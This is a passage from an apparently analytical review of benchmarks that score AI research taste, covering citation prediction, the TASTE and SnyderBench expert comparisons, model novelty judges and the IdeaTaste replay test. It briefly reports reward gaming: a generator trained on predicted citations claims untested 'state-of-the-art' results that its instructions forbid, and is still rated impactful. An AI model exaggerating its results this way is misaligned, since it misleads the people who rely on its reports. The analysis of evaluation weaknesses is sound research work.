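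The test is circular. Judge was trained to predict citations, Thinker was trained to propose ideas that Judge would rate highly, and the three voters then answered the same question that Judge had answered in training. Nobody carried out any of the generated ideas, so none has citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest carrying out some of them. In defence of the vote, they report that the same three models were right on 84.4 per cent of pairs of real papers. But real abstracts describe completed work, while Thinker writes abstracts for imaginary papers and is trained to make them attractive. Voters that are accurate on real abstracts may be easily misled by Thinker's.

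One of their comparisons suggests that Thinker learned largely how to write ideas that language models prefer, with a smaller contribution from citation data. They trained another version of Thinker with an ordinary small language model in place of Judge, so that the reward involved no training on citations. This version still beat the base model 73.0 per cent of the time, and 70.5 per cent on the later papers. Since 50 per cent would mean no improvement, roughly 60 to 75 per cent of Thinker's gain was available without any citation data.

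Kale and colleagues tried to reduce the circularity in their idea generator by training the reward model on one half of their papers and the generator on the other half, which makes it harder for the generator to exploit memorised examples. They also gave the generator the goal of a real paper that it had not trained on, and a model judge (a language model used to grade proposals) decided whether the generated idea was at least comparable in expected contribution to the work in that paper. The table shows how often the generated ideas met this standard across 7,472 goals.

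| Model judge | Untrained generator (%) | Trained to imitate real ideas (%) | Then trained on predicted citations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 27.3 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 | 59.5 | 81.8 |
| Majority vote | 30.7 | 26.6 | 51.7 |

All three judges preferred the final generator, and none of them had been used in its training, so it did more than exploit quirks of its own reward model. But the judges disagree about how often it matches human researchers. It does so on a fifth of the goals according to GPT-5.1 and on four-fifths according to GPT-4.1. A measure that varies this much between judges can't show whether the ideas are better than human ones.

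The historical citations also affect the evaluation less than they seem to. The judge is given the human idea's citation class and told to apply a higher standard when that class is high, but it still has to predict how the generated idea would have fared. Kale and colleagues also report a score that gives more weight to success against highly cited ideas, but the published figures don't match the formula. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the final generator failed on 18 per cent of goals. Even if those goals all had the most-cited human ideas, the formula would give about 2.0, but the paper reports 1.75.

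An example in the paper shows what a generator can learn from this kind of training. For a goal about detecting faked faces, the final generator proposed a design that would "achieve state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", though nobody had built or tested it. The instructions had forbidden such claims, and specifically the phrase "state-of-the-art", but the idea still counted as impactful. The untrained generator's proposal for the same goal made no such claim.

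Fixing the goal makes the comparison fairer, because the human and the model work on the same question. But it creates another problem for a test of research directions, because a human has already chosen the question and only the choice of method is left to test. Thinker has more freedom to choose a question, although it too starts from a human-written paper that was already heavily cited.

### Work that citations reward late

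All these studies assume that citations track value. The most obvious exceptions are papers that go unnoticed for decades, which bibliometricians (researchers who study publication records) call sleeping beauties. Earlier studies had treated them as rare, but they relied on arbitrary cut-offs for how long a paper had to sleep. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, introduced a measure without cut-offs and applied it to 22 million papers. Draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. If ℓ(t) is the height of that line in year t and c(t) is the actual number of citations, the paper's beauty coefficient is

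B = Σ [ℓ(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t)),

with the sum running from publication to the best year. A paper whose citations rise steadily to their peak has B = 0. One with no citations for ten years and then 20 in the next has B = 90, enough to place it among the top 1 per cent of papers.

Ke and colleagues found no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, which are papers that receive few citations for years and then many. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper behind principal component analysis, now a standard statistical technique, saw its citations start to climb in 2002. The same happened in 2007 to a 1958 paper on making graphite oxide, and in 1994 to the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete. Among the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, about 80 per cent received at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields. A specialist rating such a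 paper when it appeared would have had to foresee what another field would need.

Still, these cases are a weaker objection to citations than they first appear. Of the 15 most extreme, 13 began to be cited heavily between 1994 and 2007, which suggests that many of them were picked up because of general changes, such as the growth of the literature or the rise of new fields that needed old techniques. A reviewer in 1901 could hardly have foreseen those changes. Citations to nearly 90 per cent of papers had already peaked and fallen sharply by the time of the study, so an early count misses little for most papers. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) likewise describes delayed recognition as fairly rare, and says that highly cited papers commonly receive most of their citations within three to five years.

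However, these exceptions can include some of a field's most valuable papers. Scientific citations may also miss practical use. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated the beauty coefficient for 852,919 papers, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.09, so papers that scientists were slow to notice were hardly more likely than others to be noticed late by inventors.

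Citation delay is a bigger problem because it seems to affect original research more than other research. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, measured a paper's novelty by whether its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to unlikely combinations. They followed 1,056,936 articles from 2001 across all fields. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up in the most-cited 1 per cent, but less likely to be among the top-cited papers when the count covered only the first few years. Their citation counts also varied more, and they appeared in less prestigious journals than expected. Their extra citations came from other fields, and they had no significant advantage in their own.

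Models trained on young papers can undervalue novel directions whose citations arrive late. Suppose a conventional direction earns 10 citations in its first two years and 20 afterwards, while a novel one earns 5 and then 45. A model trained on two-year counts will learn to prefer the conventional direction, although the novel one earns more citations in total (50 against 30). If human researchers sometimes choose the novel direction, a test based on early citations will count that better choice as a mistake. Tong and colleagues' tests on 2025 papers have this weakness, as does *TastyBench*, with its 15-month window. The same bias could give a better AI system too low a score if its choices were more novel than people's.

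### Why citations could still reveal better judgement

An important advantage of using citations rather than experts' opinions as the measure is that an AI system can score higher than the experts. If the test counts agreement with an expert as success, the expert gets a perfect score by definition and the system can at best tie. Citations depend on many people's choices over several years, and experts predict them poorly, so an AI system could predict them better than any expert does.

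A system might well have such an advantage, since it can learn from many more outcomes. Judge succeeded on papers that appeared after its base model's release, which shows that some of what it learned applies to later research. Such a system would be useful to anyone who wants to know which work other researchers will take up.

A paper's citations are not independent opinions of its value. In the standard models of citation that Ke and colleagues review, a paper's chance of receiving a new citation rises with the number it already has, so a small early lead can grow into a large one. A system that predicts citations well may have learned what attracts early attention, such as a fashionable topic or a confident abstract. Citations also don't solve the problem of missing counterfactuals.

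A fair test would give experts and an AI system the same pairs of research plans, matched by topic and budget, before any work began, and ask which plan in each pair would be cited more. Citations would be counted after about five years, with those from other fields counted separately. Suppose that experts chose correctly 60 per cent of the time and the system 65 per cent, and that their errors were unrelated. The test would need about 1,500 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The NIH, which funded an average of about 4,700 of the grants in Li and Agha's sample each year, could probably assemble that many from one or two years of awards. However, the model would be long out of use by the time the citations were counted.

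## Expert ranking: AI judgement scored against researchers' preferences

Citations take years to accumulate, and some research has no outcome that anyone could check even then. This is true of many questions in AI safety, where a proposal may concern risks from systems that nobody has built yet, or ways to tell whether a model is trying to deceive its users, which depends on knowing what the model believes. The usual substitute is expert ranking, in which researchers say which of several proposals they prefer and an AI system scores a point whenever it picks the same one.

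The AI Safety Taste Evaluation, or *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), is a test built at Anthropic and its Fellows Program. It contains 92 pairs of research proposals, each labelled with the one an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77 per cent of the time. Of the 19 models they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the labels most often, at 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

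### How the labels were made

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write all 135 proposals, each about 250 words long, on 45 questions. To come up with the questions, the model read 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to fellows, and worked backwards to questions that might have prompted them, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests don't cover. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a series of filters, most of them run by the same model, cut the 80 to three.

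Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals. For each question, four of them rated the three proposals from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (what a full-time safety researcher might propose), and gave their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They first worked alone for 90 minutes on five questions, then spent an hour discussing their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each researcher spent about ten minutes on each proposal in total.

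Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so that persuading a partner could not count as agreement. Before discussion, agreement was 53 per cent, close to chance. After discussion, counting only preferences held with strong confidence, it was 68 per cent. Agreement was lower with either step alone, at 59 per cent for strong-confidence preferences before discussion and 49 per cent for all preferences after it. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57 per cent, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging doesn't. But the 68 per cent is based on about 60 comparisons and is the highest result from several combinations, so some of the rise may be luck.

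Fable 5 classified 129 disagreements between researchers in the recorded discussions by cause. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one did not know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such errors. In another 23 per cent, the two had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21 per cent, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Neither researcher need be wrong in these last cases, which is a problem for a test that assumes one proposal in each pair is better.

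For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher had strong confidence in both ratings after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. The two proposals could answer different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the labels, and three researchers, including that one, supplied 79.

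### Where the 77 per cent comes from

When two proposals answered different questions, often no second researcher had rated both. Baig and colleagues therefore took a score for each proposal from someone who had not discussed it with the researcher who supplied the label. They counted it as agreement if the preferred proposal had the higher score. Seven pairs produced only ties, and average agreement on the other 85 was 77 per cent.

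They suspect that this figure is slightly too low, because two people may use the five-point scale differently. Agreement was 83 per cent on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals. Other choices of pairs lower the estimate, which ranges from 70 to 82 per cent depending on which pairs the ten-appearance limit removes. Four proposals still appear ten times each, and excluding them leaves 52 pairs, on which human agreement is about 70 per cent. Fable 5 scored 62 per cent on those pairs, but with so few, the eight-point gap could easily be chance.

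### How the models scored

Each model estimated the probability that the researcher who labelled a pair of proposals had preferred one to the other. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's estimates across both orders of the proposals, with and without the questions the proposals answered. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 58. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, with 41.

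With 92 pairs, a score from pure guessing has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If 19 models all guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60 per cent, as Fable 5 did. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was not guessing. With more reasoning effort, its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent, and from 46 to 58 per cent in a second format where it rated one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both formats. However, both formats used the same 92 pairs, so a set that happened to favour Fable 5 would have helped it in both.

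The models did especially badly when both proposals answered the same question. The table shows accuracy for five of them.

| Model | All pairs (%) | Different questions, shown (%) | Different questions, hidden (%) | Same question, shown (%) | Same question, hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60 | 69 | 61 | 31 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 59 | 66 | 65 | 33 | 53 |
| Opus 4.8 | 55 | 59 | 61 | 33 | 44 |
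| Opus 5 | 51 | 52 | 59 | 22 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 49 | 49 | 28 | 50 |

Both the researchers and the models were told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question. Yet for 42 per cent of same-question pairs, the models' written justifications relied mainly on this criterion. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on average, but only to about the level of guessing. There are only 18 such pairs, so the individual figures are rough.

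The order of the proposals also biased the models' judgements. Swapping them changed one model's probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points, and models more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate.

Baig and colleagues also had five models judge which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' importance ratings correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings were almost unrelated to their own preferences but had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers'. An accuracy of 60 per cent on balanced pairs corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2, so the novelty ratings predicted the researchers' preferences better than any model's overall verdict did. The models could apparently detect something the researchers valued, but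 gave it little weight in their overall verdicts.

Two features of the test probably make the models look worse than they are. The first is restriction of range, which also affects the records of funded grants. Because Opus 4.6 had already discarded the proposals it rated poorly, the remaining ones differ mostly in ways that it missed or did not value. Opus 4.6 scored 45 per cent on TASTE, but might have done much better on an unfiltered set. Other models with similar preferences would share this disadvantage, but the human researchers would not.

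Second, the main scores come from models told to predict a particular researcher's ratings, whereas the human score of 77 per cent comes from people giving their own opinions. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgement instead, Opus 5 rose from 51 to 62 per cent, Sonnet 5 fell from 52 to 46, and Fable 5 stayed at 60. The models' own judgement is the fairer comparison with people and is closer to what a laboratory would want from a system that sets research directions.

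### Discussion for humans but not for models

One reader of the study objected that the researchers could discuss the proposals and revise their scores, but the models could not. Human agreement was clearly above chance only after discussion, so the result might reflect discussion more than human taste.

One author accepted both facts but defended the design. All the models could reason at length before answering, and the author argued that a good reasoning model should use that time better on its own than when a script makes it imitate a conversation between two people. The author therefore considered varying the amount of reasoning the more principled way to increase the models' effort, but agreed that it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after discussion.

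The published figures give little reason to think that a researcher working alone would have beaten Fable 5. For proposals on different questions, researchers with strong confidence and a two-point gap agreed with others 79 per cent of the time after discussion, but only 59 per cent before it. The models judged different pairs, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the models' scores. A fairer test would have individual researchers label the final 92 pairs without discussion, and would let several copies of a model discuss them.

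### The highest score a better judge could get

Even with perfect experimental conditions, a test based on agreement limits how well a superhuman judge can do. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that the label and another researcher each identify it with probability q, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

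If agreement is 0.77, q is about 0.87. A perfect judge would agree with the label exactly when the label is right, and so would score about 87 per cent. A judge who is right with probability p would score

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

which means that Fable 5's score of 60 per cent corresponds to being right about 64 per cent of the time.

A system can therefore beat the human score by at most ten points. One that made half as many errors as the researchers would be right 93 per cent of the time and score 82 per cent. A test would need about 600 independent pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that advantage. TASTE has 92 pairs, which are not all independent because many share a proposal.

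The labels may be more accurate than the other researchers' scores, since they come from people who were highly confident. We can't tell from the 77 per cent agreement rate, because many combinations of accuracy would produce it. For example, if the labels were right 95 per cent of the time, the other researchers would be right 80 per cent of the time, and a perfect judge would match the labels 95 per cent of the time.

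A system could also score above the limit by copying the experts' mistakes. When 38 labels come from one researcher, knowing that person's habits would help a lot. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier ratings, one model justified its prediction by describing a researcher as a cautious scorer who marked down ideas that relied heavily on synthetic data. Giving models both the examples and the scoring instructions raised Kimi K3 from 59 to 66 per cent but lowered Opus 5 from 51 to 41. If the limit is 87 per cent, a model that scores 95 must be reproducing some of the errors in the labels, and is not necessarily a better judge than one that scores 87.

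Such copying can be detected on pairs where the other researchers disagree with the label. If they and the label are equally accurate, the label is right on half of these pairs, so a judge who looks only at merit should agree with it about 50 per cent of the time. A judge who imitates the labeller would agree with it more often. Fable 5 agreed with the label on 56 per cent of the 16 contested pairs and 64 per cent of the 63 pairs where the other researchers supported the label. Kimi K3's figures were 56 and 57 per cent. Sixteen pairs are far too few to show whether the models were judging merit or imitating the labeller.

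The biggest problem is the assumption that experts' errors are independent. Researchers in one field read the same papers and learn from the same mentors, so they may overrate the same fashionable approach. Suppose every expert prefers the worse proposal in some share of the pairs, and their errors are independent in the rest. The table shows what happens if agreement stays at 77 per cent.

| Pairs on which all experts are wrong | Score of a perfect judge | Score of a judge who shares those errors but makes no others |
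|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| 5% | 82% | 87% |
| 10% | 76% | 86% |
| 20% | 66% | 86% |

If the experts make the same errors on about a tenth of the pairs, a perfect judge scores no better than they do. If they do so on a fifth, the perfect judge scores 11 points lower and ranks below human researchers. The ratings can't show how common these shared errors are, because agreement between experts looks the same whether they are right or wrong. Only the results of the research could show the difference, and TASTE exists because those results are so hard to obtain.

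The filters make TASTE even less useful for detecting superhuman judgement. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear preference, which made the labels more reliable but removed most of the disputed cases, where a better judge would have had the most to add. TASTE is better suited to testing whether a model has reached the experts' level on fairly clear choices. Baig and colleagues suggest using it to check whether new training methods improve a model's judgement, which doesn't require measuring anything beyond that level.

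### AI proposals against a political scientist's best papers

TASTE compares how people and models judge proposals, but a model wrote all the proposals, so it can't show whether people or models propose better directions. In one of two small attempts to find out, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare AI proposals with paraphrased human ones. The researchers preferred each kind about half the time, but they also agreed with one another only about half the time. With ratings that noisy, even a large difference in quality would produce an equal split.

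In the other, Baig and colleagues entered two AI proposals in a real selection round for the Fellows Program in December 2025, without telling the selectors. The proposals came from an earlier system, and the team had picked them by hand from 40. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Because people chose which proposals to enter, an average rank for one of them is weak evidence of the system's own taste.

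Hall and Myers (2026) ran a larger comparison in political science. Their paper, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, introduced SnyderBench that November, naming it after James Snyder, a leading political economist who had been Hall's adviser and frequent co-author. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, then made 15 attempts. This produced more than 260 usable proposals.

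Graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were doctoral candidates in American politics, chosen because they did not know Snyder's work well. The graders judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly. They also judged which proposal would teach more about an important question, assuming nobody yet knew the answers. The first judgement tests experimental taste and the second tests problem selection, so SnyderBench separates the two more cleanly than TASTE, whose labels come from one overall score.

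Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's 9 per cent of the time, and almost every model released before 2026 did worse than Snyder. Early models tended to suggest simple comparisons that leave many other explanations open, such as comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not. Almost all models released from January 2026 onward beat Snyder's published designs. They used natural experiments, in which some accident of law or timing affects otherwise similar places differently. But graders mostly found the new models' research questions less valuable than Snyder's.

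The choice of comparison probably accounts for part of this split. Snyder's papers had already succeeded, whereas nobody had picked out the best of the models' 15 attempts. If a model and Snyder were equally good at choosing questions, but the test used only the best tenth of Snyder's, the model's question would win 5 per cent of the time, even with perfect grading. So a poor result for the models doesn't show that they choose worse questions than Snyder did before anyone knew which projects would succeed.

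The comparison of study designs may favour the models. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, while the models could learn from methods that economists and political scientists have developed since. A good doctoral student today would have the same advantage. Published papers also describe studies completed with real data, whereas a proposal can rely on records that don't exist or a natural experiment that isn't valid, and graders reading a short summary may not notice.

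Hall and Myers say they would like to test the models against ideas Snyder has not yet published. That would remove the advantage of known success and the difference in date. But Snyder would presumably offer his better ideas, so the models should be allowed to choose their best ones too.

Hall and Myers suggest two explanations for the result on questions. Models may not yet have learned what makes a question in political science important, or the quality of a question may not mean much in such a field, in which case models have nothing to learn. The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers also wonder whether people value a question partly because another person came up with it, which would make it what the economist Alex Imas calls a relational good.

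The graders' lack of agreement is compatible with a modest overall preference for Snyder's questions. If each grader independently picked Snyder's question 60 per cent of the time, two graders would agree on only 52 per cent of pairs, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Blind grading counts against the idea of a relational good, since graders can't favour a question for being human-written unless they can guess its source. It is also too early to conclude that good questions don't exist in political science. The safety researchers in TASTE agreed only 53 per cent of the time at first, but agreed much more often on the choices they were confident about after discussion. Hall and Myers could try the same procedure with their graders. If agreement stayed near 50 per cent after discussion, even among confident graders, it would be more plausible that the field has no good questions.

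### Whether models can replace the human graders

Expert time is the main resource these tests use, and judging the 600 pairs needed to detect a halving of errors would take a lot of it. Hall and Myers used AI graders, which suggests that a model could do the grading with less expert time. Many developers of systems that generate research ideas already use a model to judge the ideas' novelty.

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), a team led from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the Hebrew University, tested how well AI judges the novelty of research ideas. They took papers submitted to the ICLR conference and used the text of their reviews to find clear cases. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with a score in the top tenth of its area. A paper with the opposite record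 counted as not novel. Since conference reviewers often disagree, keeping only the extremes makes the labels more reliable but also makes the test easier. A model removed the results from each abstract, leaving only the idea.

They also paired the novel papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced in one attempt from only the name of a research area, and assumed that these ideas were less novel. To check, a computer science professor compared 30 of the pairs without knowing the sources and chose the human idea every time. The strongest judge had got 25 of those 30 pairs wrong.

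The six judges, from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, were sensitive to wording. In one version of the instructions, they were told that reviewers at a leading conference had found only one of two ideas novel, and were asked to identify it. In another, they were asked which idea was novel, with no mention of reviewers. On pairs of human and AI ideas, switching from the first version to the second lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50 per cent, with ties counted as errors. It also changed the model's verdict on 55.8 per cent of the pairs. The changed verdicts show instability even if the labels are wrong, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

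The size of the effect was also hard to predict. On pairs of human papers, the same change moved GPT-5.4 by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21, so testing both on human work alone would have made GPT-5.4 look like the steadier judge. This matters when comparing AI and human directions, because researchers usually validate a model judge on human papers and then apply it to AI ideas.

Sternlicht and colleagues tried to improve the judges' accuracy, with little success. Reducing the judges' reasoning effort lowered accuracy by at most 7 points and sometimes raised it. Giving them abstracts of related papers improved accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some judges. One judge correctly called an idea novel, then dismissed it as a mere combination after reading separate papers on the two concepts it combined. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had unlimited access to literature search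 but still scored 11 points below Opus 4.6 on single ideas, at ten times the cost.

The most relevant result for claims of better AI judgement is that, in comparisons between two idea generators, changing only the judge's instructions reversed between a quarter and a third of its verdicts on average. It also moved the stronger generator's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points, which could turn a clear loss into a clear win.

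Other studies suggest that model judges also have consistent biases. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared AI-generated research questions with those that scientists had pursued in recent papers. Model judges rated the AI questions as highly novel and favoured them even more in direct comparisons, but human experts disagreed. Many of the AI questions were narrow or stayed close to their source material, and the judges often missed this unless specifically asked about it. A test that relied on such judges would overrate AI directions.

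*Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found a different bias when six models scored the novelty of 1,381 ideas that came from human experts and already had human novelty scores. The models avoided the ends of the five-point scale and gave too many scores in the middle. This is a serious weakness in a judge of research directions, because most of the value may lie in a few exceptional ones.

The novelty ratings in TASTE did track researchers' preferences, so these failures don't mean that models can't judge novelty at all. But those ratings came from a single set of instructions, and Sternlicht and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that they would still do so if the wording changed. Judges that can see how a project turned out have an easier task, because they don't have to forecast. For judges that see only a proposal, a sensible minimum is to repeat the comparison with several reasonable wordings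 and disregard any result whose winner changes.

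## Replay from a past date: predicting what researchers did and what worked

Anyone who grades a proposal has to guess how the research would turn out. Retrospective replay avoids some of that guesswork. Testers give a system only what researchers knew at an earlier date, ask it to choose a research direction, and compare its choice with what happened over the following years. Because those years have already passed, the test can take days.

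Testers can compare the AI system's choice with what researchers went on to do, or with which ideas turned out to work. The two can differ widely, because researchers pursue many ideas that fail and overlook some that would have succeeded.

### Matching what the field did next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely AI research proposals resemble the work a field later publishes. The team collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science: machine-learning systems (ways to train and run models efficiently), code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. Agents built on six language models searched this frozen collection and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The team then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same areas between January and August 2026.

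Each agent had 20 steps to search, read and write one proposal, and a standard batch contained 300 proposals. Some agents chose their own topic. Others received a topic, a map of the area's most popular tasks and methods, or a topic plus proposals that other agents had already written.

One score measures how much a proposal's citations overlap with a human paper's. If each cites 20 papers and they share 5, the overlap is 5 out of 35 distinct papers, or 14 per cent. The score combines each proposal's overlap with its closest human paper and each human paper's overlap with its closest proposal, so a batch of proposals can't score well by covering only a small part of the field.

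A separate score compares ideas. A language model summarises every abstract under five headings (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan), leaving out the results. For each 2026 paper, a search finds the five most similar proposals, and a model judge decides, heading by heading, whether any of them matches. Rare matches count for more. If a share p of the human papers match another human paper on some heading, that heading has the weight

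w = −log₂ p.

In machine-learning systems, 28 per cent of the 2026 papers matched another paper on the problem and 4 per cent on the approach. Rarer matches count for more, so a match on the approach has a weight of 4.6 and a match on the problem has a weight of 1.8. If the proposals match a paper only on problem and motivation, the score for that paper is about a quarter of the maximum.

Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against one another in the same way and called the result the human level. The proposals averaged about 26 per cent of that level for citations and 18 per cent for ideas, and no batch reached half of it on either score. Writing more proposals helped little. When two of the models wrote as many proposals as there were papers, up to 17 times the usual number, the scores rose slowly and then levelled off.

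These percentages are less precise than they look because they depend on the model judge. Three annotators checked 40 of its comparisons, and it agreed with their majority on 87.5 per cent of decisions about approaches. But about half of the comparisons in that sample were matches, while real comparisons almost never match. The sample was also too small to rule out a 1 per cent error rate, which could change the results substantially. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, choosing its own topics, matched the approach of only 0.3 per cent of the papers on automated research, against a human level of 4.5 per cent. If the judge had wrongly rejected one comparison in a hundred at random, the true figures would be about 5 and 9 per cent, and the model would have reached more than half the human level instead of 6 per cent.

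The human level is also a hard standard to meet, because people who published in 2026 could read one another's work during the year, and some groups probably published several papers on the same project. Nobody asked researchers to write proposals from the 2025 literature alone, so the test can't show whether a person would have anticipated the field better than the agents did. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the human level is a reference line and doesn't compare people and agents under equal conditions.

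The agents weren't trying to anticipate the field either, because they were instructed to propose something new and told that "Restating or incrementally tuning a retrieved paper is not a proposal". Human researchers publish plenty of incremental work, so an agent that followed its instructions well would have matched the field less. In the field of automated research, the 2026 papers overlapped with earlier literature by 10 per cent on the weighted score, and DeepSeek's proposals by only 4 to 6 per cent.

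### Broad directions and concrete approaches

Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI systems find the directions a field works on much more easily than the approaches it takes. For part of their evidence, they labelled every paper and proposal on automated research with its tasks and methods. The table shows how much of the human work DeepSeek's proposals covered when it wrote as many proposals as there were papers. Common labels count for more than rare ones.

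| What the agents received | Tasks covered (%) | Methods covered (%) | Task–method pairs covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No topic | 50.3 | 74.7 | 26.0 |
| Map of popular topics | 52.1 | 77.7 | 27.9 |
| Assigned topic | 77.3 | 89.6 | 38.9 |
| Assigned topic and other agents' proposals | 94.5 | 91.1 | 50.4 |

The agents in the last row covered nearly all the tasks and methods, but Zhong and colleagues had assigned them topics in proportion to how often those topics appeared in earlier papers. The first row is the relevant one for problem selection, and there the agents missed half of the human work on tasks. They also repeated the same subjects more often, with their ten most common tasks making up 94 per cent of their task labels, compared with 44 per cent for the human papers.

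The comparison of ideas gave a similar result. When DeepSeek chose its own topics, it missed the problems researchers worked on about as badly as the approaches they used. In automated research, 19 per cent of the 2026 papers shared a problem with another 2026 paper, while DeepSeek's proposals matched 2 per cent. That is 11 per cent of the human level, compared with 6 per cent for approaches. In machine-learning systems, DeepSeek reached 4 per cent of the human level for problems and 6 per cent for approaches.

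### What a low match means

A low match can mean that the system chose worse than the field, or that it chose something better that nobody tried. One of the 2026 papers shows how hard it can be to tell which. It concerns models made of many sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few are active at a time. A small device can't hold all the experts in memory, and fetching the missing ones is slow. The human researchers trained the model to reuse recently used experts, which nearly doubled its speed on one device. An AI instead proposed predicting from the user's prompt which experts the model would need and fetching them early. IdeaTaste counts this as a failure to match the human approach. But nobody has built the AI version, so we don't know which is faster. If the AI version is faster, the score penalises an improvement. The agreement scores that Baig and colleagues used have the same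 weakness.

Zhong and colleagues tried to settle the question with a blind review. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers, half of which had a match in the other group. The reviewers rated expected success by choosing one of five ranges, from below 10 per cent to above 70 per cent, which Zhong and colleagues converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Group | Expected success | Feasibility | Overall rating |
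|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers with a match | 69.0 | 74.5 | 50.0 |
| AI proposals with a match | 54.2 | 66.1 | 39.2 |
| Human papers without a match | 72.4 | 76.3 | 49.0 |
| AI proposals without a match | 46.6 | 61.5 | 37.9 |

The gap in expected success was 15 points among matched documents and 26 points among unmatched ones. Zhong and colleagues infer that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities, and that low matching reflects poorer taste.

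This is some evidence that the proposals were worse, but it is weaker than it looks. The reviewers read abstracts, and those of finished papers usually report that the method worked, which gave the reviewers a reason to rate the papers as more likely to succeed than untested plans. They also often recognised the proposals, labelling 86 per cent of them as AI-generated, compared with 39 per cent of the papers.

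Comparing matched with unmatched proposals avoids most of these problems, since both groups were untested. Their expected success differed by only about 8 points. If single ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible on this scale, that difference would have a standard error of 4 to 6 points and could be due to chance. Their overall ratings were almost the same.

The review also gives reason to doubt that matching measures quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the highest ratings of the six, only slightly below those of the human papers. But when the agents chose their own topics, Llama's idea-matching score was two to five times DeepSeek's, depending on the area. Vague proposals may be easier to match.

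### Predicting which ideas worked

If the task in a replay is to predict which idea succeeded, the correct answer comes from an experiment rather than anyone's preference, so a system can score higher than human experts.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test of this kind. Experts wrote a second version of each of 200 abstracts published in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, changing the results but not the background or methods. The task was to pick the original from each pair. The 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4 per cent of the time, or 66.2 per cent on the topics they knew best. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4 per cent.

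Luo and colleagues measured each model's perplexity (how unexpected the text was to the model) on each version and counted the version with lower perplexity as its answer, so the models didn't have to state or explain a prediction. Accuracy fell sharply when the models saw only the sentences containing the results, so they were using the background and methods too. Models and experts tended to have difficulty with different abstracts. Difficulty correlated at 0.75 between one model and another, but at only 0.15 between models and experts.

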